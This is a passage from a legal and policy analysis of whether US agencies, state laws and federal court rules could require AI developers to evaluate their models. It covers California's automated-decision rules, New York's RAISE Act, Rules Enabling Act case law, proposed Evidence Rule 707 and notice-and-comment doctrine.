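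Alastair Mactaggart, a member of the agency's board and the main sponsor of Proposition 24, was one of the strongest critics. He voted against starting the formal process because he thought the draft went well beyond privacy. Business groups agreed, and the agency estimated in an economic study that the draft rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. In early 2025 a group of state legislators told the agency that it had no mandate to regulate AI generally and should leave that to the legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in April to warn of unintended consequences.

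Supporters of the draft, including labour and privacy groups, replied that voters had asked for rules on automated decisions, and that a tool that heavily influences a hiring manager can do as much harm as one that replaces her. This is a good argument for the wider definition of a decision, but a less convincing defence of the provision on language models, since a model that could make decisions about people may never do so.

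In May 2025 the agency gave up most of the disputed ground:

| Subject | Draft of November 2024 | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Software that makes a decision or substantially facilitates one | Software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| References to AI | Defined and regulated by name | Removed |
| Training a model on personal information | Assessment required if the model could serve listed uses, including as a language model | Assessment required only if the business intends certain uses, such as significant decisions about people or recognising faces or emotions |
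| Identifying or profiling people from their bodies | Business must check that the technology works and doesn't discriminate | Requirement removed |
| Risks that outweigh benefits | Business must not go ahead | Avoiding such processing is the goal of the assessment |

The fourth row is the closest the agency came to requiring an evaluation. A company using facial analysis would have had to find out whether the technology worked equally well on different groups, which is hard to do without testing it.

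#### What the final rules require

The board adopted the final rules unanimously in July 2025, the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them in September, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to larger businesses that handle Californians' personal information. A business must assess a risky activity before starting it, review the assessment at least every three years, and update it within 45 days of a significant change. It has until 31 December 2027 to assess activities that were already under way when the rules took effect. Businesses must send the agency their first summaries by 1 April 2028, and the agency or the state attorney general can demand a full assessment on 30 days' notice.

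From 1 January 2027, a business that uses automated technology to make significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs or medical care, must also tell people in advance, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Each violation of the Act carries a penalty of up to about $2,700, or about $8,000 if it is intentional or involves children. These penalties can add up, because a company that mishandles the data of a million people may have committed a great many violations.

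Some AI developers still fall within the rules. A company that trains a model to screen job applicants on real people's CVs needs an assessment. A developer of a general-purpose model might need one too if it advertises the model for that purpose or lets customers use it that way. But the assessment is about what the company does with personal information, so it wouldn't have to mention that the model can break into computer networks.

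No one appears to have sued over the limits of the agency's authority, so no court has decided whether the original draft was lawful. The final rules stay close to the Act's wording, so it would be hard to argue that they exceed that authority. The draft's provision on language models would have been much easier to challenge, because the Act never mentions them and the agency would have been regulating a technology based on what someone might do with it.

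### New York wrote a new law instead

New York's legislature passed a statute specifically about advanced AI models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, so it did not have to settle whether a regulator's existing powers covered them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which the legislature enacted in early 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

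Its main duties fall on large developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The proposed federal reporting rule uses the same training threshold. Each large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it assesses models for dangerous capabilities. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of those assessments. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

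The Act creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports, oversee developers and write rules. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than the final version. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version has no such ban and follows a 2025 California statute on frontier developers quite closely.

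Because the Act names these developers and sets out their duties, a company would struggle to argue that the legislature didn't mean to cover it. The new office could still exceed its powers. If it required every developer to use one particular test for biological risks, for example, a court would have to decide whether the Act allows that. As a state law, the Act also faces two risks that the federal powers don't: Congress could override it, and the Trump administration has ordered the Justice Department to look for ways to challenge state AI laws in court.

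### Which of these powers is most secure?

NHTSA and the FTC have the strongest positions among the bodies using older statutes, because Congress expressly gave each the power to order reports and each used it on a subject it already regulated. NHTSA asked carmakers and their suppliers about crashes, and the FTC asked consumer businesses about harm to their customers. Neither had to rely on an unexpected reading of a word like "regulate" or "telecommunications". The FTC has stronger precedents to support its orders, although NHTSA can impose stronger penalties.

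California's experience suggests that an express instruction isn't enough to protect an agency's rules if the agency reads it broadly. Under political pressure, California's agency dropped the parts of its draft about AI as such and kept the parts about personal information and decisions. Such pressure can work faster than a lawsuit and doesn't require anyone to prove that the agency was wrong about the law. A federal agency that answers to the president would be at least as vulnerable to it.

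| | NHTSA's order | FTC's orders | California's rules | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company tell the government something? | Yes, after a crash | Yes, when asked | Yes, in summary | Yes, after a serious incident |
| Must it produce new analysis? | Hardly any | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Must it test a model? | No | No | No specific test | Probably, but it chooses the tests |

A California risk assessment must describe an activity's purpose, benefits, dangers and safeguards. A careful company would test its software before signing one, but a company could probably comply with a well-reasoned document and no experiments. The RAISE Act comes closer to requiring evaluations, since a developer can hardly summarise its assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities without having made one. A developer that promises a particular test in its published framework must also run that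 test. But the Act largely lets developers choose what to promise, so they could promise rather little.

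## When does a court rule count as procedure, and could one bind AI developers?

Federal judges can also make binding rules. The Rules Enabling Act of 1934 lets the Supreme Court write rules of practice, procedure and evidence for cases in the lower federal courts. These rules govern what each side in a lawsuit must hand over to the other, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. AI developers already have to follow them when someone sues them in federal court. If judges could also use this power to require safety tests, they could do so without an agency or a new statute.

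The Act, now section 2072 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, makes court rules unusually strong, because a valid rule overrides conflicting laws once it takes effect. But the rules may not "abridge, enlarge or modify any substantive right". The Supreme Court has accepted since *Wayman v. Southard* (1825) that Congress may let courts write such rules, and it repeated the point in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), so most disputes are about the statute's limit on substantive rights. A different test determines whether an agency rule counts as procedure.

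### How does a court rule come into force?

The Supreme Court adopts the rules, but expert committees draft them. In early 2026, the nine members of the evidence committee were five judges, two lawyers in private practice, a federal public defender and a Justice Department official, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). A law professor does much of the drafting. These people know a great deal about trials but have to ask outsiders how AI systems work.

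A proposal goes from this committee to a standing committee, which decides whether to publish it. The public then has about six months to comment. If both committees still support the proposal, it goes to the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body, and then to the Supreme Court. The court must send an approved rule to Congress by 1 May, and the rule can take effect on 1 December of the same year unless Congress passes a law to stop or change it.

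The table compares two evidence rules. One is a routine amendment to Rule 801, about the use of a witness's earlier inconsistent statements. The other is proposed Rule 707, about evidence produced by AI.

| Stage | Rule 801 | Rule 707 |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | August 2024 to February 2025 | 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026 |
| Advisory committee's decision after the comments | Approved, 2 May 2025 | Held back, 7 May 2026 |
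| Proposal reaches the Supreme Court | 16 October 2025 | Not reached |
| Deadline for sending it to Congress | 1 May 2026 | Not reached |
| Effective date | Due on 1 December 2026 | December 2029 at the earliest |

Even the routine amendment took more than two years from publication. The last date for Rule 707 is based on Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), which reported in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form.

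A court rule can take effect without a vote in Congress unless it creates, abolishes or changes an evidentiary privilege, such as the one protecting what a client tells a lawyer. Congress must approve those rules by statute. Congress has also intervened more broadly. When the Supreme Court sent it a complete set of evidence rules in 1973, Congress blocked them and enacted its own version two years later.

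### What does it mean to "really regulate procedure"?

The main test comes from a dispute over a medical examination. Hertha Sibbach sued a company in a federal court in Illinois for injuries she had suffered in Indiana. The company wanted a doctor to examine her, and the judge ordered it under Rule 35 of the civil rules. When she refused, the judge held her in contempt and ordered her to jail.

In *Sibbach v. Wilson & Co.* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld Rule 35 by five votes to four. It reversed the contempt order only because another rule barred arrest for refusing a medical examination. Sibbach had argued that her freedom from such an examination was important enough to count as substantive. The majority declined to sort rights by importance because it thought doing so would lead to endless litigation. It asked whether the rule "really regulates procedure", meaning the process by which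 courts enforce rights and duties that come from other law. Rule 35 passed because an examination helps a court find out how badly someone is hurt and doesn't change what the company owes for an injury.

Justice Frankfurter, dissenting for four justices, argued that Congress had authorised judges to make civil lawsuits run more smoothly, and that this general permission didn't extend to a drastic change in public policy on the privacy of a person's body. He also gave little weight to the fact that Congress had let Rule 35 take effect, because legislators often fail to act for reasons other than approval. His argument resembles the modern major questions doctrine, and a developer would probably quote him to challenge an ambitious court rule on AI.

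*Hanna v. Plumer* (1965) made court rules harder to challenge. A woman from Ohio sued the executor of an estate in a federal court in Massachusetts. The process server left the papers with the executor's wife, as the federal rules allowed, but Massachusetts law required delivery to the executor personally. The executor argued that the state requirement governed because, under *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), federal courts generally apply state substantive law to state-law claims.

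The Supreme Court disagreed. It said a judge must apply a federal rule that covers the issue unless the committee, the Supreme Court and Congress were all wrong in thinking the rule valid. Justice Harlan agreed with the result but thought this reasoning would allow any rule that was arguably procedural. He would have asked whether a rule substantially affects the decisions people make outside court, and the method of delivering papers has little effect on how anyone drives a car or runs a business.

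#### Two tests in the same case

The justices disagreed about the limit again in *Shady Grove Orthopedic Associates, P. A. v. Allstate Insurance Co.* (2010). A medical practice said Allstate had paid an insurance claim late and refused to pay the 2% monthly interest that New York law required. Its own claim was worth only about $500, so it sued on behalf of everyone in the same position. New York law barred such class actions for penalties, while federal Rule 23 allowed them if they met certain conditions. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that Rule 23 governed.

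Justice Scalia, writing for four of those five justices, asked only what the federal rule regulates. Under his test, a rule is valid if it governs how courts enforce people's rights, but not if it changes the rights themselves, the available remedies or the standards by which a court decides who wins. He upheld Rule 23 because it lets willing plaintiffs bring their existing claims together. The financial effect on Allstate could be enormous, but the company's legal duty to pay interest did not increase.

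Justice Stevens supplied the fifth vote but proposed a different test, under which courts would also examine the state law that the federal rule displaced. Some state laws look procedural but effectively define a right, for example by making a claim much harder to prove or by limiting how much a plaintiff can recover. Stevens thought a federal rule could not override such a law, even if the rule was valid in other cases. He still voted for Shady Grove because he didn't think New York's ban on class actions was such a law.

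For years lower courts disagreed about which test to follow. *Berk v. Choy*, decided on 20 January 2026, largely settled the disagreement in favour of Scalia's test. Harold Berk sued a doctor and the doctor's employer in a federal court in Delaware after suffering complications from an ankle fracture. State law required him to include an affidavit from a medical expert saying there were reasonable grounds to believe each defendant had been negligent. He couldn't get one, so the lower courts dismissed his case.

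The Supreme Court reversed, with Justice Barrett writing for eight justices. Federal Rule 8 requires only "a short and plain statement of the claim", so a plaintiff doesn't have to provide evidence at that stage. The Congressional Research Service's *Civil Procedure at the Supreme Court* (2026) explains that a procedural federal rule displaces a conflicting state law even if the state law is substantive. Justice Jackson agreed with the result but thought the state law conflicted with Rules 3 and 12, which cover how a lawsuit begins and when a judge may dismiss it.

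In *Supreme Court Holds That State Expert Affidavit Requirements for Medical Malpractice Claims*, the law firm Gibson Dunn expects more disputes about other state laws that require outside verification. If a state required anyone suing an AI developer to attach an independent evaluation of the model, a federal court would probably disregard the requirement. New York's RAISE Act is much safer from this kind of challenge, because no federal court rule covers what a developer must publish when it releases a model.

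### Does the limit ever stop a rule?

The Supreme Court has never struck down one of its own rules under the Act, and Scalia acknowledged in *Shady Grove* that it had rejected every such challenge. The court both adopts the rules and decides whether they are lawful, whereas an agency defending its rule has to persuade judges who had no part in writing it.

John Hart Ely, a law professor, made the best-known criticism in a 1974 article, *The Irrepressible Myth of Erie*. The Act allows only rules about procedure and evidence, and separately bars those rules from altering substantive rights. If a court asks only whether a rule really regulates procedure, the separate limit adds nothing. Ely wanted courts to treat a right as substantive if lawmakers had granted it for some reason other than making lawsuits fair and efficient. Sibbach would have had a much better case under this definition, since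 people have reasons unrelated to litigation for wanting control over who examines their bodies.

Other scholars have proposed replacements for the present test. Stephen Burbank argued in 1982, from the Act's history, that Congress wrote the limit mainly to keep policy decisions for itself, not to protect state law. A. Benjamin Spencer has called for a test that would give the limit real force. A more modest approach would keep the present test but have judges read a court rule narrowly whenever they plausibly can, so that it doesn't reach substantive rights.

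The Supreme Court has sometimes read procedural rules narrowly to avoid altering substantive rights. In *Semtek International v. Lockheed Martin* (2001), Semtek had lost in a federal court in California because it sued too late under California law. It then sued in Maryland, which allowed more time. Lockheed argued that the claim was barred everywhere by a federal rule that treats certain dismissals as decisions "on the merits". The court read the rule more narrowly, partly because Lockheed's reading would arguably have altered substantive rights.

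The limit therefore has some effect even though no rule has failed it, and the committees have good reason to avoid drafting one that might. That record is also little guide to whether a general duty on AI developers would pass, because the rules in *Sibbach*, *Hanna*, *Shady Grove* and *Berk* all concerned how a lawsuit begins or proceeds, and none applied to a company that nobody was suing.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

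The judges' most developed attempt to write a rule about AI is proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. It addresses a gap in Rule 702, which requires expert testimony to rest on enough facts and on reliable methods, properly applied. If an expert relies on AI to reach a conclusion, a judge can use Rule 702 to examine the AI too. The gap arises when the witness isn't testifying as an expert, such as a police officer who runs a facial recognition program and tells the jury whom it identified without knowing how it works. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a witness from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

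The version that the committee published in 2025 would have required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's standards if they would have applied to a human witness giving the same opinion. It exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee gave the example of an AI diagnostic report, offered in a malpractice case, that concluded a doctor had missed a diagnosis. The rule would cover such a report.

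The committee voted 8–1 on 2 May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. It received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings in January 2026. The objections came from several directions:

- The phrase "machine-generated" covered too much. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared that the rule would catch location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit.
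- Parties would need expensive experts to explain complex systems, which would favour the richer side.
- The rule applied only if the party offering the evidence admitted that AI had produced it, so it did nothing about deepfakes.
- Courts had seen too few problems to justify a rule. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed and said that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

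Some critics thought a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert witness would encourage lawyers not to call one. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, supported the rule's aims but warned in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that courts could already admit AI evidence without an expert, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's reply is convincing on the law, but a new rule might still make more lawyers aware of that option.

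On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It had prepared a revised version, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) printed in its report ten days later. The revision would require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence, with other proof accepted only "in exceptional circumstances", and would require advance notice to the other side. It replaced "machine-generated evidence" with evidence produced by "artificial intelligence", and took its definition of AI from a 2020 statute. The committee agreed that this version would need a new round of public comment, but decided to consult technical experts first.

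#### Would Rule 707 make anyone test a model?

The revised rule would put the burden of showing reliability on the party offering the evidence. A prosecutor who couldn't show that a facial recognition program was reliable couldn't use its result, but the program's developer would have broken no law. The revised rule is clearly a rule of evidence, which the Rules Enabling Act expressly allows.

The rule could still lead to more testing. In an explanatory note, the committee told judges to consider whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether the other side and independent evaluators had access to it, for example through research licences. It also suggested checking whether the system had been validated in similar conditions and whether its output could be reproduced. If nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, judges should usually exclude its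 output, though studies showing a low error rate could justify admitting it.

A company that sells forensic software to police departments would have a strong commercial reason to allow outside tests, because its customers need to use the results in court. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would have much less reason, since few people buy one to present its answers to a jury. The note also would not help with most dangerous capabilities, because a court deciding whether a facial match is reliable, for example, does not need to know whether some other model can help a novice make a virus.

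#### What happened in autumn 2026?

The committee heard from the experts in Boston on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panel on Rule 707 had trouble distinguishing AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The revised definition doesn't solve this, because it includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations towards goals people have set, which, read literally, could cover the route planner in a car.

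Experts representing OpenAI and Meta spoke about a separate draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), and warned that authenticating audio and video would become increasingly difficult. Under this draft, a party that challenged a recording would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated it with AI. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than courts now apply.

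Baker Botts reported that the committee appeared split, possibly because only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* reported that most judges who responded to the survey still favoured a rule. The committee had planned to keep a deepfake rule ready and use it "without delay" if needed. But even a finished draft would normally take more than two years to go through public comment, the Supreme Court and Congress.

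Neither draft appears to have advanced since the meeting. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The civil rules committee was due to consider on 21 October whether lawyers should have to make a special certification about AI when filing documents, but its agenda materials recommended against the idea because the existing rule already gave judges enough power.

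### Could a court rule let a litigant inspect a model?

Suppose a company called Harrow releases a chatbot that tells a man to double his heart medicine. He dies, and his daughter sues Harrow in federal court. She wants to find out how often the chatbot gives this advice and whether Harrow's safeguards should have stopped it. A new court rule lets parties run their own tests on a model whose behaviour is relevant to the case, under conditions the judge sets.

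This inspection rule would probably pass the *Sibbach* test. The daughter's right to compensation comes from state law on negligence or defective products, and the rule only helps the court decide whether Harrow violated that right. It doesn't change how careful Harrow had to be, what she can recover or what she must prove. A federal judge can order a doctor to examine an injured plaintiff, so a judge can probably also order a company to let an expert examine its software.

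Harrow could object that the tests would expose its trade secrets. That might justify restricting the tests, which judges already have the power to do. They could require the daughter's expert to work on Harrow's premises, ban copying of the weights and keep the results confidential. The risk to trade secrets wouldn't make the rule substantive, because a court rule can have serious side effects on a party and still regulate procedure. But if the rule removed an established evidentiary privilege, Congress would have to approve it by statute.

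The daughter may not need a new rule. Rule 34 of the civil rules already lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronically stored information and physical items that the other side controls. Rule 45 allows similar demands to people outside the lawsuit, so she could subpoena Harrow even if she had sued only the hospital that provided the chatbot. The word "test" matters because section 705 of the Defense Production Act does not include it.

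Her request would have to be relevant to her claim and proportionate to the needs of the case. When the committee added electronically stored information to Rule 34 in 2006, it said it wasn't creating a routine right of direct access to another party's computer systems. Harrow might therefore persuade the judge that she could get her answers from stored records of its chatbot's conversations, at less risk. She would have a better argument for direct testing if the records were incomplete, or if she wanted to know how the model would respond to questions nobody had yet asked it.

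Judges are already using existing rules to obtain AI records. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Connecticut case in which a magistrate judge ordered an environmental group to hand over the prompts its expert witness gave an AI tool. The judge treated the prompts as part of the expert's method, which the other side may examine. The order is on hold until a district judge reviews it. It concerns how someone used a model and doesn't show that a court would let a litigant test the model itself.

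Within a lawsuit, the rules can impose a kind of evaluation duty. But nobody can use them until there is a case, often after someone has been hurt. The daughter would choose tests that helped her win, and she would have no reason to pay for a study of the model's hacking abilities. If Harrow settled, the testing would stop. Even if it continued, the results might remain confidential, so the government and other users might not learn about a dangerous flaw.

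### Could a court rule make every developer file its evaluations?

Suppose the Supreme Court adopted a rule requiring every AI developer to file its safety evaluations with a federal court at least 30 days before releasing a model. The rule would almost certainly be invalid, even though the information might be similar to what the daughter obtained from Harrow, and perhaps more useful because it would arrive before anyone was harmed.

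The Rules Enabling Act allows rules only for "cases" in the federal courts. A developer preparing to release a model may have no case against it, so the filing rule would fall outside the Act. The rule would also violate the Act's limit on substantive rights. Court procedure enforces duties recognised by other law, but this rule would create a new duty, because no federal law generally requires developers to evaluate their models or file the results before release.

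The filing rule would fail Scalia's test, which prohibits court rules from changing people's rights, because it would take away a developer's existing freedom to release a model without reporting to anyone. It would also fail Stevens's test, which restricts court rules further. It would fail even more clearly under the approach Harlan suggested in *Hanna*, because its whole purpose would be to affect what companies do outside court.

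| | Inspection rule | Filing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | A party to a lawsuit, or someone who receives a subpoena | Every developer |
| When? | While a case is under way | Before each release |
| Where does the underlying duty come from? | State or federal law that the developer may have broken | The court rule itself |
| What is the information for? | Deciding an existing dispute | Supervising the industry |
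| Would it survive a challenge? | Probably | Almost certainly not |

The drafters could try to make the filing rule look more procedural by dropping the general duty and saying instead that a developer without pre-release evaluations may not defend itself if someone later sues over the model. Developers would then have to evaluate their models or risk losing every such lawsuit. But the rule would decide who wins based on something negligence law may not require, which Scalia's test forbids. A presumption that an untested model is defective would be less drastic but would face much the same objection. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally leave the effect of presumptions to state law for state-law claims, which suggests that their drafters saw this problem.

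A rule about keeping records would be more defensible. Rule 37(e) already lets a judge penalise a party that loses electronic information it should have kept because it expected a lawsuit. For example, Harrow could be penalised if, after the man's death, it deleted the version of the chatbot he had used. A more detailed rule might require developers to keep the model, its safety settings and any test results once they reasonably expect to be sued. It would affect their behaviour before a case began, but only to protect evidence for that case. It couldn't require them to run tests they hadn't already done.

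A judge might also order Harrow to test its future models if the company lost the case, or approve a settlement in which Harrow promised to do so. Any power to impose such an order would come from the law Harrow had broken and the remedies available for breaking it. The order would bind Harrow but not its competitors.

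## When must an agency consult the public first, and can it avoid this by calling a rule procedural or voluntary?

A federal agency normally must go through notice and comment before making a legislative rule. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets out the process, which often takes more than a year. If an agency skips it without a valid excuse, a developer can ask a court to set the rule aside.

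Section 553 allows several excuses. An agency doesn't have to consult the public about:

- interpretive rules and general statements of policy, which are the two kinds of guidance
- rules about its own organisation, procedure or practice
- a rule that it has good cause to issue at once, because consultation would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest
- military and foreign affairs functions, or the government's own contracts, grants and property.

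The good cause exemption is mostly for emergencies. If an AI model had just broken into several hospitals' computer systems, an agency with power over the developer might issue a temporary rule immediately and take comments afterwards. Courts read the exemption narrowly, and a general worry that models are improving quickly probably wouldn't be enough.

The label "procedural" matters less for agency rules than for court rules. Under the Rules Enabling Act, a court rule that changes substantive rights is invalid, even if the judges consulted widely. An agency may make substantive rules if Congress gave it the power, and the label affects only whether it must consult the public first. The FCC, for example, couldn't gain authority over AI developers by calling a reporting rule procedural.

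Guidance is the easiest exemption to use. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency may reverse even a settled interpretation without notice and comment. An agency that already collects reports of safety defects could therefore announce, without consulting the public first, that it considers some AI model failures to be defects. But a developer could ignore the announcement and argue in court that the agency had misread the statute, and since *Loper Bright* the judge wouldn't have to defer to the agency.

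### How do judges recognise a procedural rule?

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies, has developed most of the law on this question. One of its cases, *American Hospital Association v. Bowen* (1987), arose after Congress told the health department to hire groups of doctors to check hospitals' treatment of Medicare patients. Without consulting the public, the department then told these groups which cases to review and how often. The hospitals complained that the reviews would burden them.

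The court held that the review instructions were procedural because they affected how the department looked for unnecessary or poor treatment but didn't change the standard of care hospitals had to meet. If the department had told reviewers to presume that certain operations were unnecessary, it would have had to consult the public first. The judges asked whether a rule has a substantial impact on private parties and puts the agency's "stamp" of approval or disapproval on a kind of behaviour.

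*JEM Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) made that test easier for agencies to pass. The FCC had decided to reject defective applications for radio licences without letting applicants correct them. JEM lost its chance of a licence because its application gave the wrong coordinates for its transmitter. Despite this harsh result, the court held that the policy was procedural because it didn't change the standards for deciding who deserved a licence. The court added that almost every procedural rule contains some value judgement, such as a preference for careful applications, so such a judgement can't by itself make a rule substantive.

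### The "voluntary" safety programme of 1999

The closest precedent for a voluntary AI programme is the D.C. Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor* (1999). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, issued a directive that put about 12,500 relatively dangerous workplaces on a list for a comprehensive inspection before the end of 1999. An employer could get off the list by joining the Cooperative Compliance Program, which also cut the chance of an inspection by 70 to 90%. OSHA did not consult the public before issuing the directive.

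Employers had to meet eight requirements to join. The most important was to run a comprehensive safety programme, with regular self-inspections, investigations of near misses and a way for employees to complain without fear of reprisal. The programme also had to deal with particular hazards, such as bloodborne diseases and poor ergonomics. OSHA expected employers to go beyond the law and follow voluntary standards, industry practices and even their suppliers' safety recommendations.

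The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged the directive. OSHA replied that the directive was merely an inspection plan, in which it took no view on how employers should behave, and that it had no substantial impact because nobody had to join the compliance programme. The court considered the inspection plan and the compliance programme together, and called the directive's voluntary form "a veil for the threat it obscures". Employers had to choose between adopting the safety programme and being inspected, and OSHA did not deny that an inspection could be as burdensome as a fine. OSHA had also written in the directive that it wanted to "leverage" its limited resources.

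The directive was therefore a substantive rule, even though an employer that refused to join broke no law. OSHA also argued that the directive was only a statement of policy, but admitted that its inspectors had no discretion over whom to inspect. The court threw out the directive and left OSHA free to reissue it after notice and comment. One of the three judges dissented because he thought the case belonged in a lower court first, but he agreed with the majority about consultation.

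The D.C. Circuit left agencies some room for voluntary programmes. The judges said OSHA would have had a respectable argument if it had merely let employers inspect themselves instead of undergoing an equivalent official inspection. They cited a 1978 decision that a rule requiring savings institutions to hire private accountants for their audits was procedural. But OSHA wanted employers to do more than the law required and used inspections to pressure them into it.

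### From airport scanners to union elections

In *EPIC v. Department of Homeland Security* (2011), the same court applied this reasoning to body scanners. The Transportation Security Administration had made the scanners its main way of screening airport passengers, though anyone who objected could have a pat-down instead. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued that the agency should have consulted the public first. The agency argued that it already had to search passengers and had only changed its method.

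The judges agreed with the privacy group that the agency had to hear from the public. This was required even though a change in search methods sounds procedural, because the scanners produced images of passengers' bodies beneath their clothes and affected so many people. The option of a pat-down didn't make the policy voluntary, because passengers still had to accept one search or the other.

But the court let the agency keep using the scanners while it consulted the public, to avoid disrupting airport security. The agency published its proposal in 2013 and its final rule in 2016. An agency that skips consultation can therefore lose in court and still keep its policy for years. A court might treat an AI testing rule the same way if it thought stopping the tests would be dangerous.

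*AFL-CIO v. National Labor Relations Board* (2023) shows more recently that one set of rules can contain both types. The labour board had revised its process for union elections without notice and comment. The D.C. Circuit held that the provisions on scheduling elections and on when to settle disputes about voters were procedural, but that three others were substantive, including one that gave employers more time to give unions a list of eligible voters. The distinction will matter for AI reports, because the board was changing what employers owed unions as well as how it handled its own cases.

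### Three instruments for AI developers

Suppose Congress has given an agency enough power over AI developers that the only question is whether it must consult the public first. The agency wants to introduce a reporting form, a safety test and a voluntary programme, all without notice and comment.

#### A form for reports developers already owe

If developers already have to report serious incidents, the agency can probably introduce a standard form without notice and comment. The form might ask for the date, the model's name and a description of what happened, and the agency could return incomplete forms. This would resemble the FCC's policy in *JEM*.

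The agency would have more trouble calling a change procedural if it added a question about the model's score on a biological-weapons test, because developers could argue that it had in effect required the test. Letting developers send reports online instead of by post is procedural, but cutting the deadline from 30 days to 24 hours might not be, because it might force a company to hire staff to watch its models around the clock.

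Even if a rule were exempt from section 553, the agency might still have to seek public comment. If it questioned ten or more developers, the Paperwork Reduction Act would normally require a 60-day comment period, followed by another 30 days while the White House budget office reviewed the request.

#### A test protocol

An agency that already has the right to test models can tell its own staff how to run the tests. It might choose 500 questions about dangerous viruses, decide how many times to ask each one and require two people to check the answers. Under *Bowen*, these instructions would probably be procedural, even if developers found the test inconvenient. Perhaps the agency could also let an approved laboratory run an equivalent test in its place, which would resemble the audits by private accountants.

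By contrast, a protocol that developers must run themselves creates a duty to evaluate, so the agency would need a statute that allows this and would have to go through notice and comment. It would also need both for a pass mark, because a developer whose model failed would have to change the model or keep it off the market. Calling the protocol a "measurement procedure" wouldn't remove either requirement.

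The agency could publish the protocol as a recommendation, but a court would probably treat it as a rule if officials rejected every developer that used a different test.

#### A voluntary programme

Suppose the agency invites developers to hand over each new model 30 days before release and promises to investigate every developer that declines. The 1999 case would be a strong precedent against this programme, since no law requires developers to hand over the model and the agency would be using the threat of investigation to make them do it.

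The agency could improve its position by deciding each investigation on the facts. It could reasonably consider whether anyone outside the company had tested the model, how capable the model was, and whether earlier versions had caused harm. A developer that refused to join might still be investigated, but it could also persuade officials that there was no need. A court would look at what officials actually did, and would give little weight to the promise of discretion if they investigated every company that refused and none that joined.

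| | Probably exempt from notice and comment | Probably requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Puts existing reports in a standard format | Demands information the law doesn't already require |
| Test protocol | Guides officials who may already test the model | Makes developers run the test or reach a certain score |
| Voluntary programme | Offers help, or an easier way to meet an existing duty | Asks for more than the law does and reliably punishes refusal |

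### Testing by agreement

The federal government has so far avoided these disputes by asking developers to sign agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024. By May 2026, when the other three major US labs joined them, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

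NIST (2026) announced that the agreements allow tests in classified settings and that specialists from other parts of government can take part. This would be useful for testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, since a private laboratory might not have the clearance to know the correct answers.

The center's agreements don't require notice and comment because each binds only the company that signs it, so the center isn't making a rule for the industry. But the public has no right to comment on what the center tests for, and developers don't have to give the public the results. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about testing.

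The center has since become less transparent and less stable. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Even if a new law made its tests compulsory, the center would need more money and staff to carry them out for every leading developer.

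### What did the June order ask for?

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 made the government's requests for early access more formal. The APA doesn't apply to the president, so Trump could issue the order without consulting the public. He cited no particular statute.

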